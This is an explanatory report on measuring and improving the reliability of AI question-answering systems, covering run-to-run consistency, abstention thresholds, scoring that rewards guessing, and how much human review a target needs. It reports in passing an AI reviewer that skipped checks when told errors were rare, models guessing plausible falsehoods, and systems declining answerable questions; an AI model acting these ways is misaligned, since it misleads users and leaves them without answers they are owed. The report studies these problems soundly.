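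The measure for rewording divides average accuracy on the reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, so an agent that fails on different tasks after rewording still gets a perfect score if its average stays the same. The experiments by Faghih and colleagues show that such changes in which tasks fail are common.

Scores can also vary with the simulated customer or the grader. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites tests on τ-bench's retail tasks in which replacing one simulated customer with another changed success rates by up to 9 points. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores between 57.9 and 76.8 percent for 23 runs of one tool-use test, partly because an AI judge wrote new grading criteria each time.

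Rabanser and colleagues give reasons why they could be wrong about the importance of reliability. If agents became accurate enough, it might not matter that their few errors were unpredictable. They think this would take 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy for high-stakes work without human review. They also concede that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Extending their early results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, although they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

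### Are newer models more consistent?

Studies disagree about whether better models are more consistent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied some of the same measures to five agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, that reran the code behind scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, but the test had only 39 tasks, and some of the researchers also worked on the Princeton study. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) found no significant correlation between quality and consistency. Its consistency scores ranged from 76.3 percent for GLM-4.6 to 90.2 percent for GPT-5-mini.

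Unreliable tools can also make a system less consistent. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested agents whose tools failed or stalled at random. As the failure rate rose from zero to 60 percent, the share of tasks they completed in at least one of three tries hardly changed, but the share they completed in all three fell sharply. At the highest failure rate, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 77 percent of tasks at least once and 56.5 percent every time. A question-answering system that depends on an unreliable search service could have the same problem.

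A system with a high average score can still fail completely on a single attempt. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 attempted one task ten times, scoring 1 on six attempts, 0.81 on three and 0 on one. On another task, in which web pages changed between visits, GPT-5 missed a third of the items it should have collected, while the newer Claude Fable 5 found every item.

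Some of the progress may come from reinforcement learning, which developers use to reward models for correct final answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares models before and after such training on physics problems. In all 16 comparisons, the trained model repeated its successes more often, and in 14 this contributed more to the improvement than solving new problems did.

The best evidence that newer models are more consistent comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT, the latest from early 2026. For tasks that a model had solved in at least two runs, they measured how often it succeeded across all its runs. Newer models succeeded more often on such tasks in programming, mathematics, cybersecurity and Humanity's Last Exam, a set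 of expert questions that the models answered without search.

However, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any one of them was correct. In half of the runs on the expert questions, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. A user who asks once and has no answer key should expect less consistency than these results suggest. On HealthBench's medical questions, newer models were not clearly more consistent even under these generous rules.

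## Can a system decline the questions it would get wrong?

A system that gets one question in ten wrong would be much safer if it could withhold those answers and give the rest. This requires a signal that separates the wrong answers from the right ones before the user sees them.

### From a confidence score to a refusal

Usually, the system produces an answer, gives it a confidence score, and withholds it if the score is below a threshold. Developers can get the score by asking the model to rate its confidence, by looking at the probabilities it assigns to its words, or by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, incompatible answers are a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Other systems have no visible score and learn in training when to output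 "unknown".

Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its developers sort the answers by confidence into five groups of 200. The most confident group contains 198 right answers, and the others contain 190, 170, 140 and 102. Lowering the threshold by one group at a time has these effects:

| Coverage (share answered) | Wrong answers | Risk (share of answers that are wrong) | Right answers withheld |
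|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 602 |
| 40% | 12 | 3.0% | 412 |
| 60% | 42 | 7.0% | 242 |
| 80% | 102 | 12.8% | 102 |
| 100% | 200 | 20.0% | 0 |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage. If the confidence score were useless, the curve would be flat at 20 percent, because withholding answers at random removes right and wrong ones in equal proportion. With a perfect score, risk would be zero up to 80 percent coverage and then climb to 20 percent. A smaller area under the curve means the score ranks the answers better.

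Two systems with 80 percent accuracy can differ greatly in how much their error rates fall when they answer only the questions they are most confident about. A buyer who can tolerate a 3 percent error rate could use a system that reaches that rate on its most confident 40 percent of questions, but could not use one whose error rate stays at 20 percent however many questions it declines.

### When an answer is worth giving

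The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining scores 0. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero, which means that

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
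|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The rule applies to each answer separately, so a good average is not enough. With c = 9, the threshold is 90 percent. At 60 percent coverage, 93 percent of the answers in the example are right, but only 85 percent of the third group are, so adding that group lowers the total score from 280 to 180. With c = 99, even the most confident group only breaks even.

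### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy scores a wrong answer and a refusal both as zero, so there is no penalty for being wrong (c = 0), and any guess that might be right is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models still produce plausible falsehoods. A model that guesses an unknown birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point and loses nothing if it is wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

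"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so the reward for guessing can affect the finished system. Letting the system search for answers does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores at least as well as a refusal.

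The revised version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

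| Model (percent of questions) | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to climb an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. But it reduced GPT-5's share of wrong answers by 30 points, while reducing its share of right answers by 7. For all four models, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

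Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that models can adjust to it. Telling GPT-5 that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a right one would gain raised its score under that rule from 0.05 to 0.18, even without the consistency check. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

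The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a useful safeguard. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from such scores, or that models trained under different scoring would hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers.

### A leaderboard that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, with a point added for each right answer, a point subtracted for each wrong one and nothing for a refusal. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent.

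The two rankings differ because Claude Fable 5.1 gave more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly (68 − 46). For Gemini, the wrong answers can be estimated from the leaderboard's "hallucination rate", which takes the questions a system didn't answer correctly and gives the share it got wrong, as opposed to refusing or answering partially. Gemini's rate is 11 percent, which implies that it answered about 59 percent of all questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly. About 93 percent of Gemini's answers were therefore right, compared with about 76 percent of Claude's.

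The net score corresponds to c = 1, which is low for mission-critical use. If a wrong answer cost 9 points and the models behaved in the same way, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −130. (Either might decline more often if told about the higher penalty.)

A model can have a low hallucination rate just because it declines many questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 percent, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48 percent of the questions correctly. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

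Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced it, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and that the best net score was 4.8. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model at the time, scored only 20 because it answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and about 37 percent wrongly. The rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the progress, because the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores.

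### QUASAR with the option to decline

Christmann and Weikum trained a variant of QUASAR to say "unknown". On CompMix, it declined 30.3 percent of the questions and answered 71.3 percent of the rest correctly.

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompMix, standard QUASAR | 564 | 436 | 0 |
| CompMix, abstaining variant | 497 | 200 | 303 |
| TimeQuestions, standard QUASAR | 754 | 246 | 0 |
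| TimeQuestions, abstaining variant | 597 | 146 | 257 |

On CompMix, the variant gives up 67 right answers and avoids 236 wrong ones. This is a good trade if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 times the benefit of a right one. But Christmann and Weikum warned about questions "answered incorrectly or not at all", and by that count the variant is worse, with 503 failures instead of 436. Abstention replaces many wrong answers with missing ones, which helps only users for whom a missing answer is less harmful than a wrong one.

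If a wrong answer loses 9 points, both versions score far below zero, and it is best to use neither. The CompMix figures probably understate how well both perform, because exact matching rejects many correct answers.

The same method works much less well on TimeQuestions, where the variant gives up 157 right answers to avoid 100 wrong ones. Christmann and Weikum report that 86.4 percent of its refusals there were accurate, meaning that the evidence lacked the answer. But standard QUASAR often answers correctly without such evidence, and the variant seems to have learned to withhold many of those answers. That may suit an auditor who needs a source for every answer, but it isn't the same as declining the questions the system would get wrong.

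### An analytics agent that declines by rule

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tested QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. QueryProof uses a language model with 7 billion parameters, but fixed rules decide whether it answers. The rules use a list of the company's definitions. "Gross revenue" matches one definition, so QueryProof can proceed, but "revenue" matches two, so it asks which one the user means. It declines if the question concerns a period or a quantity that the database doesn't cover. After running a query, it checks the result for problems such as missing filters or impossible values.

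Lee wrote 400 tasks about two invented companies and held back 80 for a final test. In roughly half of all 400, the correct response is to decline or ask for clarification. He compared QueryProof with a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote a query directly from each question.

| Outcome (number of tasks out of 80) | QueryProof | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 24 | 16 |
| Correctly declined or asked for clarification | 19 | 8 |
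| Wrong number for an answerable question | 0 | 4 |
| Answered an ambiguous question | 4 | 16 |
| Answered a question the data can't answer | 9 | 13 |
| Query failed to run | 0 | 16 |
| Declined an answerable question | 12 | 1 |
| Asked for clarification without need | 4 | 3 |
| Gave no answer, but not the required response | 8 | 3 |

QueryProof handled 43 tasks correctly and the larger model 24. QueryProof never returned a wrong number for an answerable question, but it answered only 24 of the 40 such questions, and getting all 24 right is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 86 percent. It also answered 13 questions that were ambiguous or had no answer, so 35 percent of its answers were unwarranted. Of the larger model's 49 answers that reached the user, 33 (67 percent) were wrong or unwarranted. Its 16 failed queries were at least visible as failures.

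On the 32 standard questions, which are clear and answerable, both systems succeeded half the time. A benchmark of only such questions would have shown no difference between them.

The comparison doesn't show that rules can replace a bigger model, because the larger model did not receive the definitions or any of the checks. Lee alone designed the data, the rules and the test, and he found that QueryProof's vocabulary included five phrases from the test questions. He removed them before the final run, but the phrases may already have influenced the design. The 80 tasks come from only 10 question templates, and when Lee accounted for that, the margin of error around QueryProof's lead included zero.

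### Errors that give no warning

A consistency check catches only the errors that change from one attempt to the next. In the Nature experiment, the check missed about a third of the wrong answers from three of the models and about two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. In these cases, the model either gave the same wrong answer twice or failed to detect that its answers differed. A second model can catch some of the remaining errors, but not those that both models make.

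Questions about things that don't exist test abstention more directly, because declining is always correct. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 made-up microbes and could answer "NA". The models answered "NA" 66 percent of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 8 percent for Llama 3.2 3B to 99.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano.

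*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to list everything they knew about 100 invented subjects, such as the Valdora Strait, and to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

The models that decline best may not be useful. When Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models about real subjects, GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, at 82.7 percent, but stated only 8.9 percent of the facts in the reference collection. A buyer who tested it only on made-up names would conclude that it was nearly perfect.

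### Thresholds and guarantees when the questions change

Lee also gave QueryProof a confidence score, fitted to its answers on practice tasks, and used a second set of tasks to choose the threshold for returning an answer. None of the answers it returned on that second set was wrong, but 35 percent of those it returned on the final test were, even though the questions concerned the same two invented companies.

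A version of QueryProof without the threshold gave 26 right answers and 2 wrong numbers to answerable questions, plus 13 unwarranted answers. Adding the threshold and the option of passing difficult queries to a larger model removed both wrong numbers but also lost two right answers, and the number of unwarranted answers stayed at 13. Lee explains that the score was trained only on answerable questions, so its training included no cases in which giving any answer was a mistake.

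The fitted score's area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.436, compared with 0.164 for the simple hand-made score it replaced. Random ordering would give about 0.35, so the fitted score ranked these 37 answers worse than chance.

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that can set a confidence threshold with a mathematical guarantee. For example, a company with 1,000 past questions and verified answers could pick the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most 49 of them wrongly. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most 5 percent, because (49 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 1) is just under 0.05, where the extra 1 in each sum accounts for the new question. The method works with any confidence score, though a poor one leads to more refusals. *Mitigating LLM hallucinations via conformal abstention*, a 2024 paper cited by Kalai and colleagues, applies the method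 to language models.

The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones. If the company buys a competitor and staff start asking about the competitor's contracts, the 5 percent limit no longer applies. The calculation would not reveal this, so the company would have to keep checking new answers.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits wrong answers only as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 30 percent of questions, a 5 percent limit allows one in six of its answers to be wrong. The limit is also an average. If a tenth of the questions are rare, the system could answer 3 percent of the common questions and 23 percent of the rare ones wrongly and still meet it.

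### Asking a model to be more careful

Giordano and Razniewski (May 2026, with new experiments added in October) tested whether prompts can make a system more cautious or more thorough by varying the number of facts they asked for, from 5–10 about a well-known subject to 100–200. They found that prompts can trade precision for recall only "to a limited extent".

| Model | Precision, fewest → most facts requested | Recall, fewest → most facts requested |
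|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% → 55.1% | 20.7% → 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.6% → 32.1% | 19.6% → 27.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.1% → 44.2% | 6.3% → 5.7% |

Asking for twenty times as many facts added less than 8 points of recall for any model, and none for Llama 4 Scout. But the loss of precision was not always small, so the prompt had a substantial and mostly harmful effect on DeepSeek.

Restricting the form of the answer worked better. When Giordano and Razniewski gave GPT-5.4 a fixed list of the kinds of fact it could state, precision rose from 54.9 to 77.3 percent and recall fell from 24.6 to 11.7 percent. More reasoning time had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Its recall rose from 17.2 percent at the lowest setting to 30.6 percent at the highest, while its precision fell from 70.8 to 54.2 percent. A company that turns up the reasoning setting could therefore get more wrong answers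 as well as more correct ones.

These experiments measure open-ended recall of facts, and a direct question may be easier to decline. Measured precision also understates actual precision, because a true statement counts against a model if the reference collection doesn't support it. Like the results of Kalai and colleagues, these results show that models respond to instructions about caution, but the response can fall well short of what the user needs.

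### What unanswered questions cost

The c ÷ (1 + c) rule treats a refusal as free. If a wrong answer costs w and an unanswered question costs a, answering is better when the expected cost of an error, (1 − p) × w, is less than a. This means that

p > 1 − a ÷ w

In the invented legal department, a wrong contract date costs $1,000 and an unanswered question costs $20 of a paralegal's time, so the system should answer only when it is more than 98 percent likely to be right. If finding the date by hand cost $200, the threshold would fall to 80 percent. If nobody could find the date before the deadline, a missing answer might do as much damage as a wrong one, in which case the system should always give its best guess.

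Refusals also create unnecessary work. In the example with 1,000 questions, a system that answers 60 percent of them withholds 400 answers, 242 of which are right. If people handle the declined questions, they will spend more than half of their effort finding answers the system already had.

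## When is an imperfect system good enough, and what would show it?

A company that rejects a question-answering system because it gets one question in ten wrong still needs someone to answer the questions, and people make mistakes too. Christmann and Weikum compared systems with a smart person who has open sources and no time limit, but few organisations can answer every question that way. A system that falls short of that person may still do better than overworked staff, and someone may catch its errors before they do harm.

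### How often people get it wrong

When Britain's tax authority measured the accuracy of its telephone advice, 89 percent of answered calls met the standard, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue and Customs handling telephone enquiries*. But 43 percent of calls in 2008–09 went unanswered.

GOV.UK Chat, a RAG system that the British government launched in 2026, has a similar accuracy score. It answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other services, using only the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 90 percent of its answers are accurate and that it answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, the two services compare like this:

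| Per 1,000 calls or questions | Accurate | Inaccurate | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax helpline, about 2009 | 507 | 63 | 430 |
| GOV.UK Chat, 2026 | 792 | 88 | 120 |

If we count both wrong and missing answers as failures, as Christmann and Weikum did, the helpline failed more than twice as often as the chatbot. The chatbot gave more wrong answers, but only because it answered more questions.

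The comparison is rough. The helpline figures are too old to describe today's service, and people who couldn't get through may have called again. Callers also ask about their own tax records, which the chatbot can't see. The standards differ too, since many of the chatbot's "inaccurate" answers cover only part of what the user asked.

Mistakes in court can cost people their wages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had granted a default judgment. A creditor can win one without a trial if the debtor doesn't respond. In 4 percent of the cases, a major defect, such as the creditor suing too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32 percent it should have made the creditor correct the paperwork first.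 Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. The law students who did the audit took about 14 minutes per case.

The audit covered only 188 cases, so the true rate of major defects could be from about 2 to 8 percent. All of those cases were judgments that the court had granted, so the audit can't show how often staff wrongly turn down a valid request.

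An organisation without such figures could collect them as US auditors do. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), inspectors from TIGTA, which oversees the US tax agency, listened to 200 recorded calls. They found the answers generally accurate, with some exceptions, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. In another audit, described in CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*, inspectors walked into tax offices and asked one of three set questions. A company could ask its own staff a set of questions, then ask the same questions of the system it is thinking of buying.

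### What a check catches

Reviewers can raise accuracy from 90 percent to 99 percent only if they catch nine out of ten errors, and in experiments they usually catch far fewer.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had made 30 percent of the facts wrong but plausible. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

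| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The three groups were about equally accurate overall, but people who read the AI explanation missed most of the wrong answers. If reviewers caught wrong answers at the same rates for a system that is 90 percent accurate, review would raise its accuracy to 94 percent with the explanations and to 98 percent with the paragraphs. The paragraphs would also lead reviewers to reject about one right answer in six. The explanations reduced reviewers' performance the most when the answer was a list or a summary. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, all three groups did about equally well.

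The participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, and the prompt told the model to justify the answer. Experiments suggest that wrong advice can mislead doctors too, though professionals might be more careful. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The wrong suggestions therefore caused errors that these doctors would usually not have made alone.

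*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites another experiment, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted, and missed omissions about as often as false statements.

Reviewers may also check less as systems improve. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up the figures in a draft. When told truthfully that 30 percent of drafts contained an error, the reviewer always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told 3 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of extra work later. People may behave differently, but they have the same reason to stop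 checking a system that is almost always right.

A person working with a system can do worse than the system alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

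Some people don't check AI output at all. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public database that listed 2,292 court cases with invented or suspect AI content by November 2026. In one US case, eight of nine citations from a law firm's AI tool were fictitious. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the database gives no error rate, but it does show that a professional duty to check doesn't ensure that someone will. A US appeals court has proposed a rule that would require a person to verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

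Review can work well when the tool makes checking easy. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that tests each debt case against the legal requirements and links every recommendation to highlighted passages in the court file. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those who didn't. Errors fell by up to 62 percent on the requirements that took the most searching. The students had more time than court staff do, so the benefit in a real court could be larger. But hurried staff might also follow the links less often.

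A second AI could do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and together they all found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not count false alarms, which would take up a human reviewer's time.

### Turning "ready" into a decision

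*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence collected under those conditions. An organisation also has to decide how much failure it can accept, who will check the answers, and what to do when an error gets through. A court considering an assistant for debt cases might write this down as follows. (The current rates come from the Los Angeles audit, and the rest is invented.)

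| Failure | Current rate | Highest acceptable rate | Who checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment despite a major defect | 4% | 1% | An attorney reads the cited passages in every case | Cancel the judgment and search for similar cases |
| Amount too high | 10% | 3% | Software recalculates it, and an attorney resolves differences | Refund the debtor |
| Paperwork needs correcting | 32% | 15% | An attorney checks the flagged cases | Ask the creditor to amend it |
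| Valid request refused | Unknown | 5% | A second attorney rereads a sample of refusals | Reconsider the request |

The last row is necessary because a system that refused every request would meet the other three limits. The court could also set a limit at which it stops using the assistant, such as two major defects in one month's sample.

These limits are stricter than the current rates, but they don't have to be. A court might accept the current rates if the assistant halved the time people wait for a decision. It might also reject a system that makes fewer errors than its staff if the remaining errors were more serious, or if they all affected the same group of debtors.

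Someone also has to pay for the errors that aren't caught. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. An airline that counted only its savings on call-centre staff would underestimate what the chatbot costs.

### How much review a target requires

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, put numbers on the trade-off between reliability and human review. Their framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), came out in September 2026. They tested it on 16 AI systems that audited 750 hospital cases. A typical question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states how confident it is. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the hospital accepts the answer,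 and otherwise a clinician reviews the case. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of review)

No clinicians took part in the experiment. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that review gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. With Claude Sonnet 5, for example, one threshold sent 29.6 percent of cases to review. About 84 percent of the answers accepted without review were right, so overall reliability was 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86 percent.

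They used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, aiming 5 points above the target to allow for luck, and the other half to test it. A system qualified only if the lower end of its margin of error reached the target. GLM-5.2 did not qualify at a target of 76 percent. It reached 76.2 percent with only 10.9 percent of cases reviewed, but the lower end of its margin of error was 72.5 percent.

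| Share of cases that a clinician must review | Target 71% | Target 76% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9% | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% (did not qualify) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Median of all 16 systems | 29% | 39% | 62% |

Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review than Claude Sonnet 5 to reach a target of 76 percent, because its stated confidence is a worse guide to which answers are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so the hospital had few thresholds to choose from and had to review every answer for any target above the lowest.

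Differences at a single target can mislead, though. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 are equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence is the better guide to which answers are correct. But Qwen needed review of 61.9 percent of its answers to meet the 76 percent target, compared with 33.9 percent for MiniMax. No confidence threshold put Qwen close to the target, so it overshot to 87 percent.

When the reliability target reaches 85 percent, every system needs a clinician to review more than 90 percent of the cases. This is largely because the reviewer is assumed to be 90 percent accurate. No system's accepted answers were that accurate at any threshold, so reliability can't exceed 90 percent, and it reaches 90 only when the clinician reviews everything. With the 5-point safety margin, a system has to reach that maximum on the first half of the cases to qualify at 85 percent.

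A system that was right 97 percent of the time when it was confident would overcome this limit, because accepting those answers would raise overall accuracy above the reviewer's 90 percent. Models newer than these may reach that accuracy.

If reviewers are less accurate than assumed, the limit drops. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers were 80 percent accurate, the average share of cases needing review across all their targets rose from 53.0 to 76.3 percent, and no arrangement that left any cases to the AI could qualify at a target above 77.5 percent. The assumed accuracy may well be too high, because clinicians would receive the hardest cases and might see the system's wrong answer before forming their own opinion, like the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions.

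The definition of success matters as much. When Chatrath and colleagues also counted a correct verdict as a failure if the system made a serious mistake in reaching it, the average share needing review rose from 53.0 to 69.8 percent. A target of 76 percent is also below the 80 or 90 percent that Christmann and Weikum considered too low.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a system answers 90 percent of 500 test questions correctly. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

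1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points either way. That is enough to tell a system that is 90 percent accurate from one that is 80 percent accurate, but not from one that is 91 percent accurate. To show that a system that is 90 percent accurate beats staff who are 89 percent accurate, a company would need to grade nearly 15,000 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. (It would need fewer if both answered the same questions and tended to fail on the same ones.)

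Very low error rates need a different calculation. If a system's true error rate is e, the chance that it answers n independent questions without an error is (1 − e)^n. This falls to 5 percent when e is about 3 ÷ n. So if a system makes no errors on n questions, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Each error in the test raises the number of questions required:

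| Accuracy to demonstrate | Questions needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Even a perfect score on all 2,764 CompMix test questions would demonstrate an accuracy of only 99.89 percent, just short of 99.9.

A good system can easily fail such a test. One that is 99.95 percent accurate makes half as many errors as a 99.9 percent standard allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of answering 3,000 questions without a mistake. The reference answers would also have to be almost perfect, since a single wrong one could make an error-free system fail. If each answer took 14 minutes to check, as each debt case did, grading 3,000 would take 700 hours.

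The result applies only to questions like those in the test. If a tenth of a company's questions are about obscure suppliers, a representative test of 3,000 questions will contain about 300 about those suppliers. A perfect score demonstrates 99.9 percent accuracy overall but only 99 percent on obscure suppliers. The questions must also be independent. Three thousand variations on ten templates provide much less evidence than 3,000 questions that different employees asked.

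Test results can also go out of date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that results for one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the model, the prompt or the documents. A company that replaces its language model twice a year would need to repeat at least part of the test each time, preferably with new questions.

Some software must be so reliable that no practical amount of testing could confirm it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined programs on which lives depend, such as flight controls. Engineers may require such a program to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the same 3 ÷ n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of testing on 1,000 computers. Butler and Finelli also rejected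 the shortcut of building several versions and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the versions fail independently would take an equally long test.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if the only evidence of a system's reliability is a period without failures, it has a roughly even chance of getting through another period of the same length without one. A question-answering system that has answered 3,000 questions correctly, with no other evidence of its reliability, therefore has about a 50 percent chance of making at least one mistake in the next 3,000.

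Few question-answering systems need to be as reliable as flight controls. A company can afford to test for 99 percent accuracy, and a large one can afford to test for 99.9 percent. The 1993 limit on testing matters when a rare answer could kill someone. To show that a medical chatbot gives a lethal answer less than once in 100,000 questions, testers would need to ask it about 300,000 suitable questions and get no lethal answers. A hospital would do better to block questions about doses, or have a pharmacist check every answer to them, than to rely on a test of that size.

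### Releasing a system in stages

An organisation can collect evidence from real questions while few people depend on the answers, and then open the system to more of them. GOV.UK Chat went through several such stages:

| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
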